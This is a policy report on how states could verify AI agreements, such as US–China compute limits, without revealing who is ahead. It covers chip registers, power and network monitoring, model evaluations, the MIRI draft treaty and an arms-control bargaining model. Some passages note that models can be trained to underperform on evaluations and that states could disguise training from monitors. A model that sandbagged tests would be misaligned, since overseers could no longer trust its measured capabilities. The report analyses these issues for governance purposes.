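# Verifying AI agreements without revealing who is ahead

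## What an AI agreement would check, and why checking can show who is ahead

Verification lets each state in an international agreement find out whether the others are keeping to it. For advanced artificial intelligence (AI), it would mean checking the computers that train and run AI models, and the models themselves. Researchers have proposed many such checks, but in a good number of them, the evidence that a state is obeying the rules also helps its rivals work out how far ahead or behind it is.

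Suppose two rival states agree that neither will train an AI model with more than 10^27 FLOP. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, and a training run is the computation, often months long, in which a model learns from data. Runs of this size need AI chips, which are processors specialised for the arithmetic inside AI models. Companies install these chips in data centres, large buildings with enough power and cooling to run tens of thousands of them together. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 operations a second in practice, it performs about 3.1 × 10^21 in 90 days, so about 320,000 chips working together would reach the limit in that time.

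Now suppose, using made-up figures, that the first state owns 1,000,000 chips and the second owns 400,000. The first state opens some of its data centres and proves that 700,000 of its chips are serving customers or doing permitted research. This doesn't show that it is complying, because the other 300,000 could break the limit in a little over three months. To satisfy its rival, the first state has to account for most of those as well, and by then the second state knows that it owns well under half as many chips. Under a cap on training, a state promises that no large group of its chips is breaking the limit, so the check has to start from a nearly complete count of them.

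The second state may take the news calmly, or it may start buying chips or leave the agreement. The first state can foresee this and may refuse the inspectors from the start.

### Who checks whom, and why they would count chips

In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues call the state that tries to demonstrate its compliance the Prover and the state that examines the evidence the Verifier. In a treaty between rivals, each state usually has both roles. An international body could also be the Verifier.

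A Verifier can learn some things without the Prover's help, through satellite images, espionage or public sources. This unilateral monitoring gives a fair idea of the broad features of a rival's effort, such as how much it invests in computing and power supply, but does not reliably show what the computers are doing. Harack and colleagues conclude that rules about computation need cooperative monitoring, meaning inspections, declarations or installed devices that the Prover has to allow.

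AI development needs data, algorithms and processing power (compute). Verification proposals focus on chips because they are physical objects, while data and algorithms are information that is easy to copy and hide. Specialised AI chips also outperform other hardware by so much that a state cannot easily do without them. This makes chips the easiest input to control, and also a rough measure of a state's strength in AI.

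### What the rules could say

Proposals for AI agreements mostly combine four kinds of rule:

- Limits on training cap the size of a run in FLOP, as in the example above, or forbid some runs altogether.
- Registers of chips oblige owners to declare how many AI chips they hold, and perhaps where. A register restricts nothing by itself, but it supplies the total from which other checks start.
- Tests before release require a developer to put a new model through evaluations, which are sets of tasks that measure what the model can do.
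- Limits on use forbid particular applications, for instance letting an AI system launch an attack without a human decision.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a testing rule. Developers would have to test future frontier models, the most capable of their time, for how much they widen access to weapons of mass destruction. If the results pointed to an unmanageable risk, the developer would have to reduce it, and show by further tests that it had done so, before deploying the model at large scale. The paper adds a caution that applies to every rule on the list. A Verifier may prove that a run stayed below X operations, or that a model scored below Y on a risk test, and still not know whether X and Y were the right limits for keeping people safe.

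States could also make agreements that have little to do with limits. Harack and colleagues sort possible agreements into five families: transferring knowledge, transferring resources such as chips, pooling resources, preparing for emergencies, and regulating AI development and use. They estimate how well a state could verify one or two examples from each family.

| Example agreement | Verifiable today? | After five years of serious effort? |
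| --- | --- | --- |
| Share knowledge of AI risks | Yes, with political limitations | Yes, with political limitations |
| Share AI chips | Yes, with political limitations | Yes, with political limitations |
| Pool resources toward a common goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detect and respond to computational emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulate computation in data centres | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

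Most of the agreements that states could verify now ask them to give or share something. Verifying binding limits on what happens inside a data centre would require new equipment, and these agreements would also require a Prover to reveal the most.

### Declared and undeclared activity

Baker and colleagues argue that, whatever the rule, much of the work of checking it is finding out which models, data and code a state has used, so that someone can run the agreed tests on them. They divide the work into two parts.

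One half of the checking concerns declared activity, the uses of compute that a state reports. The Verifier must confirm that the reported models and outputs were produced as the Prover describes, and that they have the properties the agreement requires. If a state reports a training run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the Verifier wants evidence that this run, and no larger one, produced the model in question.

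The other half is to rule out undeclared activity. The Verifier needs to know that the work reported for each known data centre accounts for everything its chips did, and that there are no secret data centres or large scattered collections of chips elsewhere. One method is to estimate how much computing a site performed from physical signs such as its power use, and compare that with the declared work. A site with 100,000 of the chips described above could perform about 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP over 90 days. If the power record suggests that the chips were busy throughout, but the state has declared only 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP of work, the remaining 6 × 10^25 FLOP needs an explanation.

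That subtraction needs a figure for the whole site, and a national limit needs one for the whole country. A Verifier could in principle check a declared run without learning anything about the rest of a rival's chips. But ruling out undeclared runs requires the rival to reveal its total, unless some device can do the sum without disclosing the result.

Compliance is also harder to prove than a violation, because finding one hidden data centre proves a violation, but no number of clean inspections can rule out a hidden one somewhere. Harack and colleagues make two deliberately pessimistic assumptions that widen the search. They assume that developers will be able to spread a large training run over many sites with little loss of efficiency, so the search has to include small data centres. They also assume that algorithms may improve quickly, so that a given number of chips produces ever more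 capable models. If either assumption holds, the Verifier has to check more of the Prover's chips to be equally sure.

Neither group of researchers thinks that states could do all this today. Baker and colleagues confine themselves to large-scale computing, by which they mean thousands of AI chips in use for several months, and describe six largely independent ways to check it:

- security features built into the chips
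- devices that intercept the data passing between chips
- sensors that record physical quantities such as power use
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence work

They expect that a determined state could get around the chip features, intercepting devices and sensors until these have had much more research and testing. The methods that rely on people need less preparation, but it is unclear how well they would work. Harack and colleagues are somewhat more confident and think checks on data centres are possible within a few years if governments make a serious effort.

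### Three things a state may want to hide

Harack and colleagues describe a transparency-security trade-off, in which the openness that would demonstrate compliance is believed to make a state less secure. They call it the central political challenge for some of the agreements they study. A government that fears exposure will refuse inspectors whether or not the fear is sound. "Less secure" can mean at least three different things.

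A state may want to protect technical secrets that a rival could copy, including a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), the code and data behind it, and the methods its engineers have discovered. A rival that steals the weights can run the model itself. A state may also want to hide the locations and layouts of its facilities, because an address and a floor plan help a rival plan a missile strike or sabotage.

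A state may also want to hide its relative standing, meaning how far ahead or behind it is in compute, model capabilities or time. Knowing the gap would help a rival make decisions such as whether to spend more, sign, cheat or attack, even though a lead itself can't be copied or bombed. The three measures can disagree. A state with fewer chips may have better models, so a chip count is only partial evidence of who is ahead.

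A safeguard for one of these secrets may not protect another. Baker and colleagues use "confidentiality" to mean protecting sensitive information, "especially models, data, and code", above all from theft. A scheme could protect all of that and still reveal to the Verifier how many chips the Prover owns. Conversely, a government could announce its national chip total without revealing any addresses or code. This report is about relative standing, or "the gap" for short. It discusses copyable secrets and locations where a check would also expose them.

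### Where diplomacy stands

The United States and China have begun to talk about AI risks, and so far they have announced no verification of anything.

The United States and China agreed to start a new round of AI safety talks at a summit in Beijing in May 2026. By July, as Chow (2026) reported in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, former officials were recommending the talks partly because they would give Washington insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. That is a fair argument for an American audience, but a Chinese official could read it as a reason to say little.

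On 20 September the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed a system of alerts about AI incidents to Chinese officials in New York. The proposal did not cover American controls on chip exports, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). The two governments published their terms at the end of that week, after the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, had visited Washington. The American terms are in a White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the fact sheet's AI passage beside the Chinese one. The two passages match closely. Both set up a dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by or in November, and "a bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The American passage uses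 "Super Intelligence", President Trump's preferred term, where the Chinese one uses AI.

The Associated Press judged that the summit had produced no major breakthroughs (*China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, ABC News, 2026). Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody had said which incidents would justify using the channel or what the two sides would tell each other. In mid-November, public statements still did not specify who would staff it or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes's *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November* (2026). These details affect what each side could learn about who is ahead, because a government that warns its rival about a dangerous model also reveals that it has one.

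Before the next summit, Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. ChinaTechNews's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), which reported the speech, also says Trump was reluctant in September to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. On 16 November the United States tightened its restrictions on Chinese access to advanced AI chips.

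Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen three days later. The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), says Xi called for more coordination against AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. It also mentions an action plan, but for the relationship as a whole. Trump told NBC that both leaders favoured "at least minimum guardrails" and then conceded that "we didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). A day later Bessent said the two had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Udinmwen (2026) observed in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military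 AI* that neither side has explained how that will work. The agreement would limit the use of AI in weapons, and Harack and colleagues put such limits among the hardest things to verify.

Neither the September AI terms nor Xinhua's account of the Shenzhen meeting provides for inspections, chip declarations or any other check. So far the governments have agreed only to talk, and each can decide how much to reveal. The two leaders expect to meet again at the Group of 20 summit in Miami in December, as Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

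### Five views of the dilemma

If the two governments move on to limits that need checking, they will have to decide how much of the gap each is willing to show. There are broadly five views on this, some compatible. The most pessimistic is that inspections revealing enough to prove compliance may reveal too much for any agreement to be possible. A second is that states should practise deliberate ambiguity, leaving rivals unsure of their strength, because a race is more dangerous when everyone knows who is winning. A third is that a known gap makes competition safer, because uncertainty leads governments to assume the worst. Engineers and cryptographers tend to hope for selective disclosure, a check that proves an agreed fact such as "below the limit" and hides everything else. Others doubt that there is much left to hide, since satellite images, company filings and published model tests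 already show roughly where each state stands.

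## What each kind of monitoring tells a rival about the gap

Which of these views is right depends partly on how much each check reveals, which varies widely. A rival learns almost nothing about who is ahead from a camera pointed at a rack of idle chips, but could learn nearly everything from an honest interview with a senior engineer.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) surveys the methods a Verifier could use for three tasks: finding a state's AI chips, confirming that those chips are not part of a large training run, and confirming that a test of a model is genuine. The paper focuses mainly on whether a cheating state could fool each method, but its descriptions also let readers estimate what an honest state would reveal.

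| Measurement | What it must show to prove compliance | What it also shows about the gap | How precise that is |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chip register, with inspections | The state has declared nearly all its chips | Total compute and how fast it grows | High, apart from hidden sites |
| Power readings | The chips did no more work than the state declared | Rough chip count, perhaps the share used for training | Moderate, and training is easy to disguise |
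| Network readings | No large group of chips trained a model together | From almost nothing to the models themselves, depending on the device | Low to very high |
| Declared training runs | The run had the size and content the state reported | Size and efficiency of that run | High for that run only |
| Model evaluations | The model stays within agreed risk limits | What the tested model can do | A minimum, since models can underperform |
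| Interviews with staff | Nobody is working on a forbidden project | Unreleased models, new methods, plans | Hard to put a number on |

### Counting chips and metering them

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for AI agreements, seven of which include a register of chip locations. Inspectors check a random sample of the declared chips and may install cameras so that nobody can move the chips.

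The chip register has to be nearly complete, so it shows roughly how much compute a country has, and regular updates show how fast that total is growing. The type of chip determines its maximum speed, so the main unknown is utilisation, the share of that speed the chips reach in practice. If utilisation is between 30% and 50%, the highest estimate of the compute the country actually gets from its chips is only about 1.7 times the lowest.

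Hidden chips are a larger source of error, at least for small rivals. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can reliably detect only sites that draw about 10 megawatts or more, roughly what 10,000 H100s consume. (The H100 is an Nvidia chip that researchers use as a unit of computing power.) Three hidden sites of 9,000 chips each would nearly double the compute of a state that declared 30,000 chips, but would add less than 3% for a state that declared a million.

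Scher and Thiergart also describe chips that report their position by timing signals to servers around the world. The Verifier would learn only each chip's approximate location, but it could still count the chips that answered.

Withholding the register would not hide much if the state allowed power meters, because a rival could estimate the number of chips from the site's power use. Koopmanschap and Barten's figures imply about one kilowatt per H100, so a 100-megawatt site probably holds about 100,000 chips of that generation. The estimate is less accurate if the rival doesn't know which chips the site uses, since newer ones do more work per watt.

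A detailed power record might also show what the chips were doing, because training a model and serving its users load the chips differently. That would help a rival, who could then disregard the chips that only serve users. But Scher and Thiergart think a government could disguise training as ordinary service by slowing the training by perhaps 20%, a delay it could easily accept. They propose letting an inspector read the code once while recording the power signature of permitted work, then comparing later readings with that baseline. This makes the comparison more reliable but reveals the code to a foreign inspector.

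Even an honest state's readings will not match its declarations exactly. Chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory, so a state might declare a run of 10^25 FLOP when its chips performed 1.5 × 10^25. A rival that saw only the power readings would overestimate the run by 50%.

Network checks range from nearly harmless to extremely revealing. In the least revealing kind, the operator divides its chips into small groups, of 128 for example, and connects the groups with links that are fast enough for serving text to users but too slow for training a large model across groups. Inspectors only have to look at the cabling and install cameras, so they learn roughly how many chips there are and nothing about the models. The most revealing kind uses devices that intercept data passing between chips. Baker and colleagues write that these devices offer full transparency into the code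 and data that the chips exchange. Unless the device withholds that material, the Verifier could see how the rival builds its models.

### Training records, model tests and interviews

To verify a declared training run, an inspector needs to know more than its size. In Scher and Thiergart's method, the operator keeps a record of the data, the settings and intermediate copies of the model, and the inspector repeats short segments of the run to check that the results match. This can confirm practically any property of the run, including the model's design. Anyone who read the whole record would also learn how much capability the operator gets from each FLOP, which can't be learned by counting chips. Scher and Thiergart expect governments to guard such material as closely as the locations of nuclear weapons. They want the segments repeated in a data centre that both sides trust and that reports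 only whether the record is correct.

Evaluations come closest to measuring the gap. Scher and Thiergart consider them a more direct measure of progress than compute, and suggest that rivals could use them to reassure each other that both are moving slowly. The results would also let a rival estimate how far ahead or behind it is. If its models reached a certain score in March and the other side's best model reaches the same score in November, the other side is eight months behind on that test.

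The score may understate a rival's capability. The state might submit an older model or train its model to underperform, and even an honest tester may not know how to draw out everything a model can do. A test result therefore sets only a minimum on what the rival can do. Scher and Thiergart describe ways to prove that the tested model is the one a company has released, by comparing digital fingerprints of the two, but this comparison cannot show whether the company has a better model it hasn't released.

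Interviews can reveal who is ahead. Inspectors would ask staff whether they know of forbidden projects, and could check almost any rule this way. But staff who could answer also know which models are in training and which ideas worked or failed. A careful interviewer could avoid these subjects, although it is hard to ask an engineer about a secret training run without learning something about the permitted ones. Inspectors might learn nothing about the gap from fifty interviews, or learn from a single remark that a laboratory is a year ahead.

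### From a chip count to a lead in months

A chip count by itself is only a ratio. Suppose the larger state has 100,000 chips, each with a maximum speed of 10^15 operations a second, about that of an H100. At 40% utilisation, over 90 days (7.8 × 10^6 seconds), they perform:

100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10^6 ≈ 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP

A smaller state with 30,000 such chips reaches about 9.3 × 10^25 FLOP in the same period. The larger state can therefore train with about 3.3 times as much compute.

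To express this as time, a rival needs to know how fast the largest training runs are growing. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 estimate by Jaime Sevilla and Edu Roldán that the training compute of frontier models grows four to five times a year. If runs grow by a factor g each year, the lag in years is log(3.3) / log(g). The lag is about ten months at fourfold growth, nine at fivefold and 13 at threefold, so it isn't very sensitive to the exact rate.

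Those ten months measure how long ago the larger state was running jobs of the smaller state's present size, not how long the smaller state would need to catch up. Gan (2026) distinguishes the two in *Agreements Have a Clock*, an economic model of a pause in AI development. In Gan's illustrative scenario, the follower is six months behind but needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped, because 81% of the follower's initial progress comes from ideas spreading from the leader, and that contribution shrinks as the gap closes.

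Now suppose the Verifier receives only the answer that both states' runs were below 10^27 FLOP, instead of a register. The smaller state knows its own figure, so it learns that its rival's largest run was at most 10.7 times as big, which puts the rival at most about 20 months ahead. The answer sets no lower bound on the gap, so the smaller state can't rule out that it is in the lead.

Suppose that before a check, the smaller state thought its rival's largest run could be anywhere between 10^25 and 10^28 FLOP, with each tenfold step equally likely. Learning only that the run is below a limit of 10^27 would rule out one of the three steps, leaving two-thirds of the range. A register that gave the rival's compute to within 10% either way would leave about one thirty-fourth. The yes-or-no answer therefore provides about 0.6 bits of information, compared with about 5 from the register. It would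 disclose more if the limit were close to what the leading states run.

### Why compute is an imperfect guide

The calculation above leaves out differences in algorithms and data, which make a FLOP more useful to some developers than to others. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed for a given capability has fallen by a factor of three each year, and that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone reduced it by a factor of 7.2. A rival that didn't know about one year of such progress would misjudge the gap by a factor of three.

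An error of that size greatly changes the estimated gap. The table multiplies each state's compute by its efficiency, then converts the ratio between the two results into a lag under two growth rates. In one column, only the size of training runs grows, fourfold a year. In the other, efficiency also improves threefold a year, so the leader's effective compute grows twelvefold a year.

| Assumption about efficiency | Ratio of effective compute | Lag at fourfold growth | Lag at twelvefold growth |
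| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both states equally efficient | 3.3 | 10 months | 6 months |
| Smaller state three times as efficient | 1.1 | 1 month | Less than 1 month |
| Larger state three times as efficient | 10 | 20 months | 11 months |

Even a perfectly accurate chip register is consistent with either near parity or a 20-month lead. The estimate of the lead also depends on whether the rival wants to compare the size of training runs or what the models can do, because the same chip ratio corresponds to a shorter lag in capabilities when algorithms are also improving.

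The gap also depends on how each state uses its chips. Gan divides compute between serving customers, research that makes models more capable, and research that makes them safer. In the scenario, a laboratory at full speed uses 50% of its compute for capability research, 5% for safety research and 45% for customers. If the larger state divided its 100,000 chips this way while the smaller one put all 30,000 into capability research, the larger state's advantage in compute for that research would be 1.7 to 1 rather than 3.3 to 1, and the lag would be between four and five months. Gan also assumes that research has diminishing returns, so that four times the compute only doubles the pace. Even an advantage of 3.3 to 1 would then make the larger state's research only 1.8 times as fast.

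A state may also have unreleased models. Scher and Thiergart think outsiders could fairly easily gauge a widely used system by trying it or watching its effect on the economy. They think outsiders would struggle to notice cyber operations and AI development in particular. These are probably the uses a rival most wants to know about.

A chip register is therefore better evidence of what a rival could do in the next year than of what it has now. The reverse is true of test results. A Verifier who had both, and knew the size of the training run behind each tested model, could work out the rival's efficiency and remove much of the uncertainty in the table.

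### An intrusive case: the MIRI draft

The agreement drafted by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) would supply all of these together. MIRI wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task. The draft puts a coalition led by the United States and China in charge of enforcing a halt. It is a useful test case because Scher and colleagues put stopping AI above protecting anyone's secrets. They acknowledge that the plan gives up the American lead and risks leaking sensitive information.

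The draft bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP, which is a thousandth of the limit in the example above and slightly less than developers used for models near the state of the art in August 2025. Further training of existing models may not exceed 10^23 FLOP. Anyone planning a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP must first hand over all the training code, give supervised access to the data, and estimate the run's size. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run, and they check that the code uses only methods from an approved list.

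A rival would learn little from runs this small about how large a model a state could build, but it would learn a good deal about the state's skill at training models. The coalition's technical body can demand copies of the trained models and test them, and may give member states a summary of the results. Combined with the declared size of the run, even a summary could show which state's methods produce more capability per FLOP.

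The rules on chips are stricter than in most proposals. Every group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost around $500,000 in 2025, must be in a declared facility. Within 120 days, each state submits a register of the chips' location, type, quantity, how they are connected and, where available, their serial numbers. It updates the register at least every 90 days and announces each transfer two weeks ahead. A rival would learn the national total, its quarterly growth rate, and have a good idea of which sites could train a large model. Cameras, power and network measurements, and repeated workloads would then show how the state divides its chips among uses. However, the draft allows foreign inspectors less physical access to sensitive sites, such as military data centres.

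Monitoring limits on research would expose what a rival's researchers know. Scher and colleagues want to ban work that makes general-purpose training much more efficient, along with the design of better AI chips. To check compliance, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, track where they work, and place auditors inside some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, so each government could learn who the other's most important specialists are and what they were working on before the ban.

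Under the draft, the technical body must pass everything it receives or produces, unfiltered, to the United States and China. Scher and colleagues expect both powers to insist on analysing the evidence themselves. The ban on filtering is hard to reconcile with another clause, under which inspectors who visit a suspicious site may pass on only what is relevant to the agreement.

Another version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, is on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It sets the same training thresholds, but an international agency keeps information about declared training runs to itself unless it finds a violation. A state that trusted the agency could therefore accept identical limits and reveal much less about its training methods to its main rival.

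### What still matters after a halt

If nobody may train a larger model, the gap still matters, but less. Test scores for existing models still show who has the better tools today, but they no longer indicate who will win a race.

Chip counts still matter because they show how quickly a state could break the agreement. Scher and colleagues calculate that 100,000 H100s could reach the forbidden 10^24 FLOP in under three hours, while 1,000 would need about 12 days. (They assume less precise arithmetic than the earlier example, so each chip works faster.) By the same calculation, the smaller state's 30,000 chips would need nine hours, so the gap between the two states hardly matters for crossing the limit. The gap matters a great deal for a training run well beyond today's models, because reaching 10^27 FLOP would take the larger state about four months and the smaller one almost 13.

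In Gan's model, the danger grows during the halt because companies keep installing chips for permitted uses. Gan assumes that total compute doubles every six months, so after two years of compliance, a follower that started to cheat would reach the halted leader in 5.7 months instead of 12. A shorter warning time requires more monitoring, and in Gan's example the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth to the parties after about 19 months. The follower's compute relative to the leader's also matters. A follower that was still six months behind but had as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

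These figures come from an invented scenario, and Gan counts only the resources that monitoring uses, not any harm a state suffers by being open. But the reasoning gives states a motive to exchange chip counts, which they lack during a race, because without the counts neither side knows how much warning it would have. The MIRI draft also lets the two leading powers limit annual chip production, which would slow the process Gan describes. Each side would again need to know what the other is making.

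Knowledge of algorithms may become more valuable during a halt. A state that had secretly found a much more efficient method could restart ahead of a rival with three times as many chips, and the method would not show up in any register. Interviews with researchers could uncover it, so a government with something to hide would have reason to refuse them. The locations of data centres also stay sensitive throughout a halt. Scher and colleagues want chips gathered into fewer places partly because these are easier to disable, and their draft permits sabotage or military strikes against a state that breaks the rules.

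Disclosing capabilities before limiting training makes this harder. Scher and colleagues sketch what they call a hypothetical path to their agreement, in stages. In the second stage, the United States and China would tell each other every year what their most consequential AI systems can do, which hardware those systems run on, and where their data centres are and how much capacity they have. Limits on training would follow only in later stages, so during the second stage each government would know the size of the gap while both were still free to race.

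## The view that revealing inspections can make an agreement impossible

A government that discloses its AI capabilities while its rival is still free to race has to hope that the rival won't exploit what it learns. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019), Coe and Vaynman argue that rivals often cannot credibly promise not to, and that this is the main obstacle to arms control.

Coe and Vaynman argue that fear of secret cheating, the usual explanation, can't fully account for why rivals so rarely agree to limit their arms. The world spent about $2.7 trillion on its militaries in 2016, and rivals who both arm could often reach the same settlement by negotiating and keep the money. A state can remove its rival's fear of cheating by letting in inspectors, who would be certain to catch any cheating if they had enough access and who cost very little compared with an arms race. Something else must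 therefore be stopping states from opening up to inspection.

Coe and Vaynman think inspections can make an agreement impossible because inspectors would see more than compliance. A visit that confirms a base holds no forbidden missiles may also show how to attack the base. The inspecting state would gladly promise not to exploit what it learns, since the promise could win it a valuable agreement. But after the visit, attacking or arming may serve it better than keeping the promise. The other side can foresee this, so it refuses the visit.

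### The model

In the model, a Verifier and a Prover divide a prize worth 1 in every period, with no end date, and only the Prover can arm. In each period the Verifier either offers a division or takes a costly action that ends the bargaining, such as an invasion, sanctions or an arms build-up of its own. Coe and Vaynman treat these actions alike, and this section calls them all "conflict". If the Verifier makes an offer, the Prover chooses whether to open itself to monitoring, accepts or rejects the offer, and then decides whether to try to arm. If the attempt succeeds, both sides learn of it immediately. If it fails, the Verifier detects it only with some probability, which is higher when the Prover is open.

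In an AI agreement, arming could mean secretly training a model above the limit, and conflict could mean an all-out race or an attempt to cut off the rival's chips. The numbers below are invented to show how the paper's model works, and the symbols for the conflict values are simpler than the paper's.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| δ | Value today of 1 unit in the next period | 0.9 |
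| k | Cost of one attempt to arm | 0.1 |
| λ | Chance that the attempt succeeds | 0.3 |
| τc, τo | Chance of detecting a failed attempt when the Prover is closed, or open | 0.2 closed, varies when open |
| Ac, Ao | Value of conflict to the Verifier when the Prover is closed, or open | 5 closed, varies when open |
| Bc, Bo | Value of conflict to the Prover when it is closed, or open | 3 closed, varies when open |
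| Bn | Value of conflict to the Prover once it has armed | 7 |

The whole prize, over all periods, is worth 1/(1 − δ) = 10. Without a deal the Prover will try to arm, since an attempt uses up 0.1 and brings an expected gain of 1.08. Whether the Verifier tolerates this depends on a condition in the online appendix to Coe and Vaynman's *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*. The Verifier needs at least 5 to stay at peace, and the Prover can get 4.84 by trying until it succeeds. These amounts add up to 9.84, but the attempts leave only 9.73 to share. The result is conflict, which gives the Verifier 5 and the Prover 3. An agreement under which nobody arms would save the 2 units that conflict destroys.

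Any such agreement has to meet two requirements. Under the transparency requirement, monitoring must be good enough that the Prover won't cheat in secret:

δ[λ + τo(1 − λ)] × (10 − Ao − Bo) ≥ δλ(Bn − Bo) − k

The left-hand side is the chance that the Verifier finds out about an attempt to arm, multiplied by the surplus the agreement creates, which the Prover can lose by cheating. The right-hand side is the Prover's net gain from the attempt. If the Prover stays closed, the same formula applies with τc, Ac and Bc.

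The security requirement concerns the Verifier's temptation to exploit what it has seen. Rearranged, it is:

δ(10 − Ao) ≥ δ[λBn + (1 − λ)Bc] − k

The left-hand side is the most the Verifier would leave the Prover rather than choose conflict with a rival it has inspected. The right-hand side is what the Prover would get by expelling the inspectors and then trying to arm. The more the inspectors reveal, the larger Ao becomes and the less the Verifier is willing to leave the Prover.

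Let τmin be the lowest level of detection that meets the transparency requirement, and τmax the highest that meets the security requirement. Coe and Vaynman derive three corollaries:

- States can make a deal without inspections if and only if τc ≥ τmin, meaning that satellites, spies and public sources are good enough on their own.
- If openness doesn't affect either side's prospects in conflict (Ao = Ac and Bo = Bc), some level of detection between τmin and 1 always supports a deal.
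- If unilateral monitoring falls short and openness does affect those prospects, states can make a deal if and only if τmin ≤ τmax.

The second result holds even if the Prover could arm quickly and decisively while the Verifier could respond only slowly. With perfect monitoring, the Verifier is no worse off if the Prover cheats than it would have been with no deal. Both sides can therefore sign without risk and save the cost of arming.

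### What a leak does to the bargain

In the example, the Verifier can get 5 from conflict, so it will offer the Prover at most 5, which is worth 4.5 when discounted by one period. Unilateral monitoring detects cheating with probability 0.2, which is too low to support a deal because cheating is then worth about 4.69 to the Prover. If inspections leak nothing, the Prover no longer gains by cheating once the probability of detection reaches about 0.35.

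Now suppose that every extra 0.1 of detection also moves 0.2 units of conflict value from the Prover to the Verifier. At a detection level of 0.5, conflict is worth 5.6 to the Verifier and 2.4 to the Prover. The Verifier will leave the Prover at most 4.4, or 3.96 after discounting. The Prover would get 3.93 from cheating secretly and 3.68 from expelling the inspectors, so it is slightly better off keeping the deal. It would cheat if detection were below about 0.46 and expel the inspectors if detection were above about 0.66.

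| Conflict value shifted per 0.1 of extra detection | Value of conflict to the Prover once armed | Detection must be at least | Detection can be at most | Deal possible? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 7 | 0.35 | No limit | Yes |
| 0.2 | 7 | 0.46 | 0.66 | Yes |
| 0.4 | 7 | More than 1 | 0.43 | No |
| 0 | 9 | 0.78 | No limit | Yes |
| 0.2 | 9 | More than 1 | 0.36 | No |

The leak also raises the minimum, because a Verifier that expects more from conflict leaves less to reward the Prover for complying, while the value of successful arming stays the same. No deal is possible once the leak passes about 0.26 per 0.1 of detection. A check therefore doesn't have to hide everything. If successful arming is worth 7, cutting the leak from 0.4 to 0.2 is enough to make a deal possible. If it is worth 9, the states can tolerate much less leakage.

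Coe and Vaynman's evidence comes from the attempts to disarm Iraq, naval and other talks between the world wars, and Cold War negotiations. They calculate that the rivalries behind these cases account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. Officials worried about the trade-off in all three settings, but the 40% figure covers all military spending in the rivalries, so it doesn't measure how much of that spending the trade-off caused. Three settings also can't show how often other negotiations failed for other reasons.

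### Whether the gap is that kind of secret

The model applies to relative standing only if learning the gap makes conflict more attractive to the Verifier. A floor plan almost always helps an attacker, but the gap can turn out to be better or worse for the Verifier than it expected.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a Verifier thinks its rival, the Prover, is equally likely to be weak or strong in AI. An all-out race is worth 7 to the Verifier against a weak rival and 3 against a strong one, while keeping the agreement is worth 5.5. Without an inspection, racing is worth 5 on average, so the Verifier keeps the agreement. If an inspection reveals the rival's strength, the Verifier races against a weak rival and keeps the agreement with a strong one, for an average of 6.25. It therefore expects to gain 0.75 from the inspection. A weak Prover loses the agreement as a result, while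 a strong one loses nothing.

Coe and Vaynman's model excludes this kind of discovery because it assumes that both sides know everything except whether the Prover has just tried to arm. Both already know what conflict would be worth to each of them, so neither can find out that it was wrong about who is ahead. Inspections shift these values in the Verifier's favour by a known amount. Coe and Vaynman justify this by arguing that a state would already have revealed anything whose disclosure helped it.

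That is less convincing for a state's position in AI than for most military secrets. A state may have a strong unreleased AI model and no way to prove it without admitting inspectors. Inspections could then make the Verifier more cautious, contrary to what the formal model assumes. A state may also hide its strength because a rival that knew would take effective countermeasures, a possibility Coe and Vaynman mention in a note on other models. The corollaries are therefore a good guide when everyone can predict whom disclosure will help, but a weaker one when the gap between the states is uncertain.

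Harack and colleagues think the severity of the trade-off depends on how sensitive the information is, whether the check reveals more than compliance, and how much unilateral monitoring has already shown. They add in a footnote that verification could expose a state that is bluffing about its power. If a government had exaggerated its progress in AI, the gap between its claimed and actual progress would be very sensitive information.

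By this test, a national chip register is riskier than a finding that reveals only that a country is below the limit, unless a rival's intelligence services already have a good estimate of the country's chip total. Harack and colleagues expect states to find workable trade-offs for most of the agreements they study. But their paper discusses the locations of chips and military systems in more detail than relative standing, so their optimism is mainly about other secrets.

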